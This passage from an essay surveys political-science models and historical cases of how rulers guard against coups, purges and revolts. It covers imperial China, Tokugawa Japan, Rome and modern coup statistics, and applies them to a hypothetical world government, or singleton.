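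In Svolik's model, the outcome depends on how badly the ruler needs the army. A ruler who rarely needs it can keep it weak and out of politics. Tunisia's presidents did this for decades, knowing that it left them vulnerable to mass protests. When protests overwhelmed the police around the start of 2011, the army's chief of staff refused to help President Ben Ali, who fled the country. A ruler under extreme threat has to give the army whatever it wants. When the Cuban president vetoed a bill in 1936 to expand the army's role in rural schools, the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, got Congress to impeach him.

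Between these extremes, each side tests how far the other will go, and a coup can follow if either pushes too hard. In 1998, while he was still popular, Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif forced out an army chief. By 1999 his popularity had faded, and when he tried to dismiss the next chief, the army deposed him. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, shows that in the model soldiers are most likely to intervene when the threat from the masses is moderate, and reports that data on military intervention support this.

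This argument doesn't involve foreign enemies, so removing them would leave the bargain between ruler and army much as it was, except that the ruler would need the army only against uprisings. If the police could handle any uprising, a singleton could disband its soldiers and stop making concessions to them. Reaching that point might be risky. A world government born in conquest could start out facing mass resistance and unable to refuse its army anything. As the resistance faded, the government would pass through the middle range of resistance, where Svolik expects coups to be most common.

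A ruler who relies on the police may face the same problem with them. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2019) models the security agencies that stop opponents from organising. In the model, the agents can bargain in the same way, using their political influence to improve their own rewards at the ruler's expense. Such agencies would have an especially strong position in a singleton, because it would depend on them more than on anyone else.

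Guards can also bring a ruler down by doing nothing, as the Tunisian army did. Paine (2022) argues that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. Such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the ruler. A singleton's guards might also have little reason to save it if any new ruler would need their skills, and machine guards could be useful to whoever gained control of them. Rulers sometimes choose guards who would fall with them. In Syria, the Assad family filled key security posts with members of its own Alawite minority, and Svolik suggests that this gave the officers reason to fear for all Alawites if the regime fell. This method doesn't require a foreign enemy, but it works only while the guards have cause to fear the population, so it is a poor way to end guarding.

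A growing ability to control people may also change what a ruler wants. Slantchev and Matush (2019), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, find that rulers who can fully suppress political activity do so, while rulers with a more moderate capacity may allow open opposition. On this account, a singleton with better surveillance might move from tolerating some dissent to preventing all of it, rather than maintain the same security with less guarding. Total guarding could then rise even though the threat had not.

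### Able advisers and loyal ones

A ruler also needs people who can tell a serious threat from a harmless one, and the people best at this may be the most tempted to change sides. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin set out this loyalty–competence trade-off in a 2011 paper on dictators and their viziers, or chief ministers. They give a simplified version in their 2026 survey, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*.

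In one model, a dictator faces a challenge that may be weak or strong. A weak challenge always fails, and a strong one succeeds only if the dictator's chief lieutenant joins the enemy. The lieutenant always recognises a strong challenge but may mistake a weak one for strong. A more competent lieutenant makes this mistake less often, so the dictator wastes less money on harmless enemies.

The enemy offers a bribe to a lieutenant who believes that the challenge is strong. If that belief is correct, the dictator falls and a lieutenant who took the bribe goes unpunished. If it is mistaken, the dictator survives and punishes the traitor. An incompetent lieutenant is more likely to be mistaken and so demands a larger bribe. The smallest bribe that works equals the punishment multiplied by the odds that a challenge is weak and by the share of weak challenges that the lieutenant misjudges.

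Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that a challenge is weak. A lieutenant who mistakes half of the weak challenges for strong ones will betray the dictator only for a bribe worth more than twice the punishment. One who mistakes a tenth of them will do it for a bribe worth more than 0.4 times the punishment. A lieutenant who never made a mistake would accept any bribe, because a challenge that looked strong would be sure to succeed with the lieutenant's help.

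For a singleton, the frequency of strong challenges matters most. If only one challenge in a hundred were strong, the more competent of those two lieutenants would want a bribe of 9.9 times the punishment. Rulers with few dangerous enemies can therefore more safely employ competent advisers. If no challenge could succeed, there would be nobody worth defecting to and the trade-off would disappear. Abolishing foreign states brings a ruler closer to that position only if the strong challenges came from those states. If the strongest challengers were always other insiders, the lieutenant would face nearly the same temptation as before. However, failed plotters would have no foreign country to flee to, which would make punishment more certain and betrayal riskier.

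McMahon and Slantchev dispute the trade-off. They treat competence mainly as the ability to win a fight, which a ruler gets without paying extra, whereas weapons and troops are expensive. A ruler who fears an able general therefore does better to give him fewer troops than to appoint an incompetent one who will waste them. They cite what happened to Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the Iran–Iraq War as evidence. The two sides mean different things by competence, so they could both be right. Rulers might want able commanders with small forces, and also advisers who cannot tell when the regime is about to fall.

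A study by Mattingly (2022), which Egorov and Sonin describe, examines a case close to the singleton's. It covers 12,000 appointments in China's armed forces. As the leadership's worries shifted from foreign threats to domestic ones, it favoured politically loyal officers over those with combat experience. If this pattern held for a government with no foreign threats at all, its guards would be loyal and mediocre, and it would get bad advice and badly run departments. Foreign competition limits how much competence an ordinary state can give up for loyalty. A singleton would have no such limit, so this hidden form of guarding could grow as the outside threat went away.

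Propaganda can make the trade-off easier. In another of Egorov and Sonin's examples, citizens think there is a 40 percent chance that the leader is strong, and would remove a leader they believed to be weak. With honest news, the leader would survive 40 percent of the time. Instead, the leader sets up a news system that always reports strength when the leader is strong, and also does so two thirds of the time when the leader is weak. Citizens know how the system works, so after a report of strength they think there is a 50 percent chance that the leader is strong, which is just enough for them to keep the leader. The leader now survives 80 percent of the time. Subordinates are also less tempted to betray a ruler who looks stronger, so the ruler can hire more competent ones.

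Access to other sources of news weakens this effect. Egorov and Sonin cite research using 1989 data from East Germany, where people who could check official news against Western television disapproved of censorship. A singleton would face no foreign broadcasters, so it could get more protection from the same propaganda. However, the model leaves out the resources needed to set up the news system, and it requires the ruler to stick to the agreed mixture of truth and lies. If officials could report strength every time, the reports would carry no information and citizens would ignore them.

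The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, and none of the figures would help forecast what happens to a real regime. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the vizier paper's two co-authors calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates.

### Allies who could expel one another

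A singleton might have a small ruling group, such as a council, a board or a set of party leaders. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin asked in 2008 which such groups would stay intact if nobody could make a binding promise. Egorov and Sonin's survey gives the main results.

In one model, each member of a ruling group has some amount of power, and any subgroup with more than half of the total can expel everyone else and divide up what they had. The survivors can then purge again, so before joining a purge, each member has to consider who would be next. A group is stable if no smaller subgroup holding more than half of its power is itself stable.

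With equal members under majority rule, a group of one is stable, but a group of two is not, because the slightest advantage lets one member expel the other. A group of three is stable because any two who expelled the third would become an unstable pair, and neither wants to risk being the one who loses. A group of four is unstable because three of its members can safely expel the fourth, and groups of five and six are unstable for the same reason. A group of seven is stable because a majority would have to contain four, five or six people, and none of those groups would last. The stable sizes are always one less than a power of two, so the next are 15 and 31.

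The exact stable sizes mean little because they depend on the model's assumptions. In another example from the same survey, two equal members cannot remove each other, and the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4 and 8. In each version, fear of the next purge can hold a group together. Nobody in the model spends anything on guards. The model also has no outsiders, so it fits a singleton better than it fits any real country.

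This stability is fragile, however. If one member of a council of 15 dies, half of the remaining 14 can expel the other half. Egorov and Sonin model Stalin's death with a group of leaders whose powers are 20, 10, 5, 4 and 3. The group is stable while Stalin, with 20, is alive. After he dies, the three weakest members have a combined power of 12 and can eliminate Beria, who has 10. Those three are then stable, because any two could outvote the third but would not trust each other afterwards. A death at the top can therefore set off a purge even if nobody's aims have changed, in addition to creating the problem of choosing an heir.

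Unequal growth can have the same effect as a death. In the group with powers of 5, 4 and 3, if the strongest member's power grows 2 percent a year faster than the others', it will exceed their combined power after 17 years, and that member can then expel them both. To prevent this, the members would have to monitor one another's wealth, staff and machines, and limit whatever grew too fast. This guarding has to continue as long as anything in the economy is changing, but it need not grow if the members' relative power changes slowly. Caplan's stagnant world state could manage this easily, whereas a singleton undergoing rapid technological change might have to rebalance its council constantly.

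The model leaves out a restraint that outside enemies place on purges. Real governments that purge their generals or ministers become weaker against their rivals, as Stalin's army did before the German invasion of 1941. In the model, a purge wastes nothing, and the winners divide a fixed prize among fewer people. A singleton would have no outside enemies, so it would be closer to the model than a country with dangerous neighbours is, and its leaders would lose less by turning on each other.

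A ruler could try to replace this mutual fear with trust. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, describe a 2008 model by Roger Myerson in which lieutenants cannot be sure that a leader will reward them after winning. The leader therefore accepts limits on his power, and the lieutenants support him only while he respects those limits. Egorov and Sonin also point out that authoritarian leaders have worse commitment problems than democratic ones because less prevents them from breaking their word. No foreign court or creditor could hold a world ruler to a bargain, so the lieutenants would need enough power to enforce it themselves. They could also use that power to stage a coup, but a ruler who took it away to feel safer would be breaking the promise that had kept them loyal.

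## The history of large states with few outside rivals

The closest historical parallels to a singleton are the few states that ruled nearly everyone within their reach for centuries, most obviously imperial China, Tokugawa Japan and the Roman Empire. Their rulers had to deal with real generals and tax collectors, so historians can study how much these rulers guarded against internal threats and why they did not do more.

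China, Rome and Tokugawa Japan all had outside rivals. *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run* (Dincecco and Wang 2018) cites an estimate that early modern China was at war with other states in 56 percent of years, slightly more often than England or France. Rome fought Persia in the east and Germanic peoples in the north. Tokugawa Japan came closest to having no rivals, since no foreign power seriously threatened it between the 1630s and the 1850s.

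The empires people study also tend to be ones that lasted, which makes unified rule look safer than it was. The Qin kingdom conquered the last of its Chinese rivals in 221 BC. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, the First Emperor then melted down confiscated weapons and moved 120,000 powerful families to his capital. He died in 210 BC, and courtiers rigged the succession. The next year, conscripts facing execution for arriving late started a revolt that spread across the country. The dynasty was gone by 206 BC, 15 years after it unified China. Its own subjects destroyed it, though steppe nomads on the northern border had tied down part of its army.

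### Rebellion in imperial China

Dincecco and Wang counted major land conflicts between 1000 and 1799, and found 1,468 in China and 856 in Europe. Europe had about 85 sovereign states at a time on average, and China had 1.5. Most of the European conflicts were between states, whereas more than 65 percent of the Chinese ones were rebellions and civil wars. That is over 950 internal conflicts, or more than one a year. Conflicts led by regional elites against the emperor made up over 20 percent of the Chinese total, and mass revolts another 30 percent.

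The difference is partly a matter of labels, since a war between two regions counts as internal only if one emperor claims both. Still, the totals show no sign that unification ended large-scale fighting. They fit the objection, raised by a reader of the *Singleton* essay, that a world government would turn wars between states into conflicts within a single state. But a count of conflicts doesn't measure how many people died or how often the throne was in danger, and most of these revolts never came near the capital.

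Dincecco and Wang argue that unity strengthened Chinese emperors against their own elites. European nobles and merchants could threaten to move to a neighbouring state, so kings who needed their taxes gave them a say in government. Chinese landowners could not make that threat. Under a singleton there would be no other state to move to, so by this argument its ruler would have even less need to bargain.

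Chinese rulers answered rebellion with more control. The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) set up more than 500 garrisons, at first on the borders and later throughout the interior, and tended to put them where revolts had been common. The soldiers farmed when they weren't fighting, and their sons inherited their posts, so the garrisons cost the treasury little. Prefectures that had more garrisons under the Ming have more government offices today. It seems that guarding increased and was never cut back, although an area that was always hard to govern might attract both garrisons and offices.

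Revolts could also strengthen the elite's ties to the emperor. *Internal Conflict, Elite Action, and State Failure* (Dincecco and Wang, 2018) finds that Chinese elites traditionally turned from their clans to the imperial government for safety in times of conflict. During the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, which nearly toppled the Qing dynasty, the emperor ran out of money and asked local gentry for help. He gave them more school places in return, which improved their sons' chances of entering the civil service.

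While rebellion from below persisted, danger from inside the palace fell. From the Song dynasty (960–1279) onwards, emperors chose officials by examination instead of relying on hereditary nobles, and usurpers became extremely rare. Six Qing emperors ruled in succession from 1644 to 1850, with the throne passing from father to son each time. The examinations are one of the better historical examples of a safeguard whose required effort levelled off, because emperors had to maintain them but did not have to make them ever stricter to keep nobles from seizing the throne.

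### Why the Qing did not hire more watchers

The Qing dynasty (1644–1911) governed a growing population with a nearly fixed number of officials and soldiers. *Size and dynastic decline* (Sng, 2014) attributes this to the difficulty of supervising distant officials.

The argument is that extortion by local officials limits how much an emperor can tax peasants without causing a revolt. For example, if peasants revolt once they lose more than 30 percent of their income, and officials extort 10 percent, the emperor can safely take 20 percent. When the economy grows, there is more to steal, but the punishment and the chance of detection stay the same, so officials steal a larger share. If they take 20 percent, the emperor has to cut his share to 10 percent or face a revolt. Past a certain point, his share falls so much that the state's revenue shrinks even as the economy grows.

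The emperor could not simply punish officials more harshly. His information was poor, so harsher punishment would also have hit honest officials, who might then have refused to serve. Nor could he simply appoint more inspectors. In a 2011 draft of the article, Sng points out that where one person holds all the power, each new agency also needs that person's own supervision. This is a real case of Hobbes's regress of watchers.

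Distance was probably a greater obstacle than the size of the hierarchy. In Sng's example, every two officials need one supervisor, so doubling the number of tax agents from four to eight triples the number of supervisors from two to six. But as the hierarchy grows, this ratio settles at about one supervisor per agent, which a growing economy could afford. A richer emperor still could not get good information from far away. In 1853, news that rebels had captured a major city 1,000 kilometres from Beijing took eight days to reach the court.

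The figures in Sng's draft fit the argument:

- China's population rose from under 150 million in 1650 to over 400 million in 1850, while the number of counties stayed at about 1,500. The average county magistrate governed slightly over 100,000 people in 1700 and nearly 300,000 in 1850.
- The state's revenue would have fed and clothed 9.6 percent of the population in 1685 but only 2.3 percent in 1848.
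- Around 1820, land tax per head was lower in prefectures further from Beijing, which also had fewer counties for their area. Distance from two earlier capitals had no such clear effect on the number of counties, so the pattern was probably not just a leftover from previous dynasties.
- In the first half of the nineteenth century, the average magistrate made an estimated 30,000 taels (a unit of silver) a year illegally, on top of an official income of at most about 2,300.

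The army didn't keep pace with the population either. In the southern province of Guangdong, the main provincial force had about ten soldiers per thousand inhabitants in the mid-1760s and about three around 1820. Across the country, total guarding was roughly flat and the guarding share fell. But commoner rebellions, rare since the 1680s, returned in the 1770s and became more frequent until the Taiping Rebellion, so the flat total isn't good evidence of saturation.

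Sng says complacency did not cause the troop cuts. In 1834, after two British warships had sailed up the Pearl River, the Daoguang emperor called his gun platforms useless and wrote that the army had decayed. He had no money to spare, so he did not strengthen either. His remark was about a foreign threat, so it is only indirect evidence of how he felt about his subjects. The timing is stronger evidence, because we would expect a state that cut its guards out of confidence to rebuild them when revolts returned.

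Other scholars think emperors had less reason to want a bigger state. *State capacity and great divergence*, a 2014 article on Qing China, argues that a ruler with a monopoly of power, a huge territory and a long time horizon could end up with low taxes and a stable dynasty. Dincecco and Wang describe Debin Ma and Jared Rubin's argument that emperors deliberately left tax collectors unsupervised, because officials who could hide their bribes were more loyal. If so, some of the extortion was a way of guarding against internal threats, since it paid officials to stay loyal. By one estimate, magistrates' illegal income was about 45 million taels a year, more than the roughly 40 million in silver taxes that reached the state in the 1840s. Guarding may therefore have grown a good deal without appearing in the budget.

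Both explanations may hold for different periods. Light taxes did bring a long peace in the early eighteenth century, and an emperor could be content with them then, but a century later his successors had no good way to abandon them.

For a singleton, the reason guarding levelled off matters more than the levelling off itself. If emperors felt safe enough, a world ruler might also stop expanding the guard. If they couldn't supervise more guards, better surveillance would remove that obstacle, and a world ruler might go much further than any emperor did. Sng explicitly excludes growth from technology that also improves monitoring.

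The Qing court eventually got around the supervision problem during the Taiping Rebellion by letting provincial governors raise their own armies and keep more of the taxes they collected. These armies put down the rebellion, but the court never fully recovered the powers it had given away. In 1911, province after province declared independence, and the dynasty ended within months.

### Japan's lords and their hostages

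Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. He and his successors left about 260 lords in charge of their own domains, with their own taxes and soldiers. Some of the largest domains belonged to families that had fought against him. The Tokugawa developed several controls to keep the lords from rebelling, and most were in place by the 1640s.

The shogunate's best-known control over Japan's lords was alternate attendance. From 1635 the shogun required lords to spend every other year in his capital, Edo (now Tokyo), and within a few years the rule covered nearly all of them. A lord's wife and heir had to live there permanently, so he left hostages behind whenever he went home. Guards at road barriers looked for guns going towards Edo, which might mean a revolt, and for women leaving it, since a lord who planned to rebel would first try to get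 his family out.

Other rules limited what a lord could do at home. From 1615 he could generally keep only one castle, and he needed permission to repair it or to arrange a marriage with another lord's family. The Tokugawa had also inherited a largely disarmed countryside, because an earlier ruler, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, had ordered peasants' weapons confiscated in 1588. Villagers still kept many muskets for scaring off wild boar, and officials mostly settled for registering the guns.

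The lords paid for nearly all of this. Attendance commonly took up half or more of a domain's cash spending, mainly for mansions and staff in Edo and less for the journeys. None of that money went to weapons, which suited the shogun. Even so, he didn't try to make the burden as heavy as possible. In the 1635 code, he told lords to bring fewer retainers because large processions were wasteful and hard on the lords' subjects.

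Over the next two centuries the controls settled into routine, and some of them loosened:

- In 1651 the authorities uncovered a plot by masterless samurai to set fire to Edo and seize the shogun's castle. Many of these men had lost their positions when their lords died without an heir and the shogun took the domain. Part of his response was to make it easier for dying lords to adopt an heir, so that fewer samurai would lose their masters.
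- In 1665 the shogun released the hostages that the lords' chief retainers had been sending to Edo, though he kept the lords' own families.
- In 1722 the shogun Yoshimune needed money and halved the lords' time in Edo in return for rice. He restored the old rule about eight years later. No lord rebelled in between.

Tokugawa Japan is the best evidence among these cases that guarding can level off without a collapse soon after. Expense does not explain why the shoguns stopped adding controls, since the lords paid most of it. Poor supervision is also a weaker explanation than in China. Sng and Moriguchi (2014) compare the two countries and argue that Japan's smaller territory was easier to monitor. They find that Japan's rulers taxed more heavily and provided more public services, and that their revenue kept up better with changes in population. The shoguns probably could have watched the lords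 more closely but saw no need to.

It helped them that the population stopped growing in the early eighteenth century, that military technology barely changed, and that the government let in only a few foreign traders and forbade its subjects to go abroad. This resembles the stagnant world state that Caplan described, where the ruler's task stays the same from one generation to the next. A singleton with fast-changing technology would not have this advantage.

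The threat from the lords remained. No army challenged the shogunate for more than two centuries after a large rebellion at Shimabara in 1637–38, although peasant protests became more common. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate had to let the lords spend more on defending the coast. In 1862 it cut their required attendance in Edo to about 100 days every three years and allowed their families to go home. When it tried to restore the old rules two years later, many lords ignored it. By early 1868 Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains whose lords had been on the losing side in 1600, had overthrown it.

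The shogunate loosened its rules in 1862 because foreign pressure had already weakened it, so it might have fallen even if it had kept them in place. Yoshimune's relaxation in 1722 had done no harm when the lords had no crisis to exploit. The comparison suggests that the controls mattered much in only a few years. A ruler who cannot predict those years has a reason to keep the controls in place all the time.

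### Rome's emperors and their soldiers

Roman emperors were far less successful at protecting themselves. Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer, studied the 69 rulers of the unified empire from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in AD 395. His paper *Time-to-death of Roman emperors followed distinct pattern* (2019) reports that 43 of them, or 62 percent, were assassinated, killed themselves or died in combat, about one every ten years. Some, such as Valens in 378, died fighting foreign enemies, so these figures overstate the danger from inside the empire.

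Saleh borrowed a method engineers use to study when machine parts fail. The risk of a violent death was high in an emperor's first year, fell until about the eighth and rose again after the twelfth. His fitted curve puts that risk at roughly 16 percent in the first year, 4 or 5 percent in the eighth and 14 percent in the fifteenth.

The last figure is the least reliable. Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, object that Saleh's curve implies that every emperor would have died violently if he had reigned long enough. In their own model, about a quarter never would have. In both models the risk falls for years, rises and then falls again, but it jumps suddenly at about year 13 in theirs and climbs more gradually to a peak at about year 15 in Saleh's. One of the researchers told Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian science news service, that rivals may have given up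 waiting for the emperor to die naturally, or that old enemies may have regrouped. The data include only 43 violent deaths, so a few emperors killed at similar points in their reigns could also produce a jump.

In remarks published by Georgia Tech (2020), Saleh concludes that the main cause was "not structural in nature" but lay in the people involved. This is hard to accept because the pattern lasted four centuries under very different emperors. Ramos and colleagues also find that emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer than those who seized it or received it in other ways. Inheritance may have protected them by leaving less room for rival claims, but the difference could also arise because men seized power mostly in violent times, when any emperor was in danger. The contrast with six peaceful Qing successions also suggests that institutions mattered.

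The Praetorian Guard is the classic case of the guardianship dilemma. Augustus created it to protect the emperor, and under his successor, its commander gathered it in one camp at the edge of Rome. In AD 41 some of its officers killed Caligula. Other guardsmen proclaimed his uncle Claudius emperor, and he promised each of them 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay. In 193 the guards murdered Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus, who ruled for nine weeks.

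Septimius Severus, who took power from Julianus, dismissed the guard and replaced it with a larger one drawn from his own legions. He also stationed a legion near Rome. Constantine abolished the guard for good in 312, after it had fought for his rival, but he still needed bodyguards and used other units for that role.

Emperors also came to pay more for soldiers' loyalty. In the two centuries after Augustus, ordinary legionaries got only one raise, of about a third. Between 197 and about 212, Severus and his son Caracalla at least doubled legionaries' pay, and emperors met such costs partly by putting less silver in the coins. Severus reportedly told his sons on his deathbed to enrich the soldiers and ignore everyone else. Higher pay did not make emperors secure, because any challenger could promise more, and soldiers went on making new emperors. One of Caracalla's own guards killed him in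 217, and over the next seventy years emperors rose and fell faster than ever.

After becoming Roman emperor in 284, Diocletian roughly doubled the number of provinces and separated most governors from military command, so that fewer officials had both money and troops. In a 2020 preprint, Ramos and colleagues calculate that reigns averaged 11 years from 284 on, compared with seven before. The difference is only marginally significant, and the earlier average includes the decades just before Diocletian, when reigns were exceptionally short. His reforms also required many more officials, so if they worked, it was by increasing the effort spent on guarding against internal threats.

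Rome differs from a singleton mainly in its frontier armies. Emperors kept large forces on the Rhine, the Danube and the Persian border to fight foreign enemies, and the commanders of those forces, including Severus, repeatedly marched on the capital. Ramos and colleagues also cite research that links low rainfall to hungry troops, mutinies and the murder of emperors. A world government with no frontiers could disband such armies and remove the most dangerous of Rome's internal threats, but it would still face a threat from the guards in the capital.

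The Roman Empire survived most of these murders. For subjects in the provinces, a new emperor often changed little beyond the face on the coins. Rome kept its system of government going reasonably well for centuries, even though its emperors had very little security.

### Whether states weaken with age

Three famous empires are too few to show whether regimes become safer or more fragile as they age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) examines the question using the lifespans of 324 premodern states over five thousand years. It checks the results against a second database, which covers 291 polities, according to the website Resilience.

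Their method, survival analysis, measures what proportion of the states that reached a given age ended soon afterwards. If age made no difference, that proportion would be the same at every age, as an earlier study of 42 empires had found. In the larger sample, the risk of ending rose over the first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by comparison, keeps doubling every six or seven years. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) adds that the pattern was similar in Europe, the Americas and China, where dynasties lasted at most about 300 years.

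The main difficulty is what counts as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the database behind the main sample, in which an end can be a complete collapse, a foreign conquest, a change in the form of government or just a new dynasty after a coup. The published rates therefore combine dangers that a singleton would face with dangers it would not, so they don't show the rate at which states end from internal causes alone.

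The choice of states might also explain some of the rise. Kemp included only states whose institutions could work without a ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died would probably fail that test, and one that lasted five years may have left no record. Leaving out such short-lived states makes young states look safer than they were. Kemp also excluded 30 polities because their dates or their status as states were unclear. These included the Papal States and the Venetian Empire, which lasted for many centuries.

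The risk may have levelled off because weaker states disappear first. If every state becomes more fragile with age but some are much sturdier than others, the survivors are increasingly the sturdy ones, and the average risk can stay flat even while each survivor weakens. This sorting cannot explain the rise in risk over the first two centuries, because it lowers the average.

If the early rise is real, premodern rulers' efforts to protect their states did not keep the risk steady for the first two hundred years. Either the threats increased or the guarding got worse. Both happened in Qing China, where corruption grew and the army shrank relative to the population. A new singleton might then have to increase its guarding for generations just to stay as safe as it was at the start. The later plateau is better for a ruler, but if the risk levels off above zero, every state will still eventually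 fall.

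## Statistics on coups, purges and revolts

Records of modern dictators cover far more rulers than histories of old empires, so researchers can compare rulers who took a precaution with those who did not. But the records span only about eighty years, and every ruler in them governed one country among many.

### How modern dictators lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik looked at all 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

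| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses "coup" for any forced removal by insiders, with or without soldiers. His 205 cases therefore include factional defections, such as the one that replaced Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964. Foreign powers directly removed only 16 leaders, so abolishing foreign states would leave most of the dangers to a leader in place.

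The 68 percent is a share of the dictators who fell from power, so it does not show how likely a dictator is to face a coup. Svolik leaves out leaders who lost an election, handed over power under the regime's own rules or died naturally in office, including any who had defeated every plot against them.

Giving each fall a single cause also hides how revolts and coups work together. In Romania in December 1989, crowds turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu, but his rule collapsed only when the army refused to go on using force against them. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion* counts the October 2025 change of power in Madagascar as a military takeover, but reports that a mass uprising of young people led an elite army unit to oust the president and install a colonel. The 11 percent figure therefore probably understates the importance of popular revolt, which can quickly turn loyal guards against a ruler.

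A few dictators escaped the danger from their own circle. Svolik calls them "established autocrats", rulers so powerful that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. He argues that they are rare because allies can usually rebel while the ruler is still grabbing power. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion ended Saddam Hussein's rule, and Muammar Qaddafi fell to an uprising. These rulers are the nearest modern equivalents of a secure world ruler, and they kept guarding against internal threats. When Stalin died in 1953, his police were holding a group of doctors over a plot the police had invented.

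A leader can also fall while the regime survives, as when one general replaces another. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) therefore track whole regimes, covering 4,587 country-years of autocracy between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. A related dataset by the same researchers covers 280 regimes from 1950 on. Dividing 280 by 4,587 gives about 6 percent a year, which is higher than the true rate of regime collapse because China's regime and several others were still standing in 2010.

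### The decline in coup attempts

The most widely used list of coups comes from the political scientists Powell and Thyne. They count open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the head of government, and they call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They exclude plots that never lead to action.

Other researchers define coups differently. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes conspiracies, and lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The Banks archive, an older collection whose definition the Center for Systemic Peace reproduces, also includes successful revolutions. These choices greatly affect the totals. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Powell and Thyne's data contain only 245 successful coups for 1950 to 2024, about half the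 Cline Center's 472 for a slightly longer period.

Coups have become much rarer since the 1960s. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état* gives an estimate of 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, or seven or eight a year, about half of them successful. The news site Noon Post puts the total since the 1950s at 492, which implies only two or three a year since 2010. Successful coups fell from nearly four a year to just over one. These rates are rough because Powell and Thyne revise their data and have announced substantial revisions for late 2026.

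Africa has partly reversed the trend. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports eleven coups there between 2020 and 2025. According to Index on Censorship, Powell counted 13 attempts on the continent from 2021 to 2023, eight of them successful. Sources agree less about failed attempts. Noon Post lists at least seven since 2020, while *Coup Contagion* lists five, even though it includes one in Benin as late as December 2025. Failed coups are easier to miss, and people can disagree about whether they were coups at all.

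About half of coup attempts have succeeded, both before 2010 and since. Successful coups therefore seem to have become rarer because fewer people attempt them, not because rulers have become better at defeating attempts. This matters for a singleton because the best-studied form of coup-proofing makes attempts more likely to fail rather than reducing their number.

### What rival armed forces do

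Many rulers build armed forces outside the army's chain of command, such as presidential guards, militias and militarised police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. One of them, Erica De Bruin, tested it with data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years.

Counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) examined sixteen coup attempts in detail to find out why. One possible reason was that officers in separate forces rarely meet and so find it hard to plan together. The cases gave more support to a second reason, that members of the rival force fight back because they expect a new military government to disband or demote them.

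Counterbalancing does not deter attempts, however. In her 2020 book, De Bruin finds that creating a new rival force is associated with a higher risk of a coup attempt the following year, probably because regular soldiers resent losing money and status. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* notes that she could not rule out that rulers may create such forces because they already expect trouble. The kind of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no clear effect.

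A coup attempt is also more likely to turn into a civil war if a rival force exists. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but a coup in 1965 set off a civil war. De Bruin therefore concludes in *6+1 Questions* (2021) that counterbalancing may leave regimes "more, not less, insecure".

A made-up example shows how the two effects could cancel out. Suppose a ruler faces a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of attempts succeed. If a new force cuts the success rate to a third but raises the chance of an attempt to 6 percent, the chance of a successful coup stays at 2 percent a year. If the resentment then fades and the chance of an attempt returns to 4 percent, the risk drops to about 1.3 percent.

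If De Bruin is right that the danger comes mainly from creating a new force, a ruler would do best to build one, get through the dangerous period and then maintain it, because each additional force would provoke the army again. This would be a reason, apart from expense, for guarding to level off.

Ordinary states have another reason to stop adding rival forces. Powell (2014) points out in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* that these forces weaken a country in war, because they take resources from the regular army and make it harder to coordinate. A singleton would have no other states to fight, so it could divide its forces much further. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster find that rulers copy the level of counterbalancing they see in countries with a similar history of coups. A world ruler would have no other countries to copy and would have to learn from their own mistakes,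 and the first serious one could end their rule.

Niger shows that a rival force does little to settle the guardianship dilemma. In 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded the presidential guard, overthrew the president it protected. When mutinous soldiers attacked sites around the capital on 29 August 2026, the guard saved Tchiani. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) cites a diplomatic source who said the guard retook an air base with Russian help.

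In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou attributes the coup attempt to how Niger's military ruler, Tchiani, promoted officers with personal ties to him while junior officers and frontline soldiers suffered in a worsening war against jihadist insurgents. Earlier, soldiers at one remote garrison had mutinied over poor living conditions and shortages, then detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. A singleton could face such insurgents too, and if it kept fighting them in a distant region, it could lose the loyalty of the troops it sent there.

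### Rulers purge when they are safe

A ruler can also weaken the army by purging it, which means dismissing, demoting, jailing or killing officers who might be disloyal. Officers who see a purge coming may strike first, so the rulers who most fear a coup may not be the ones who purge most. In Uganda in 1971, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him.

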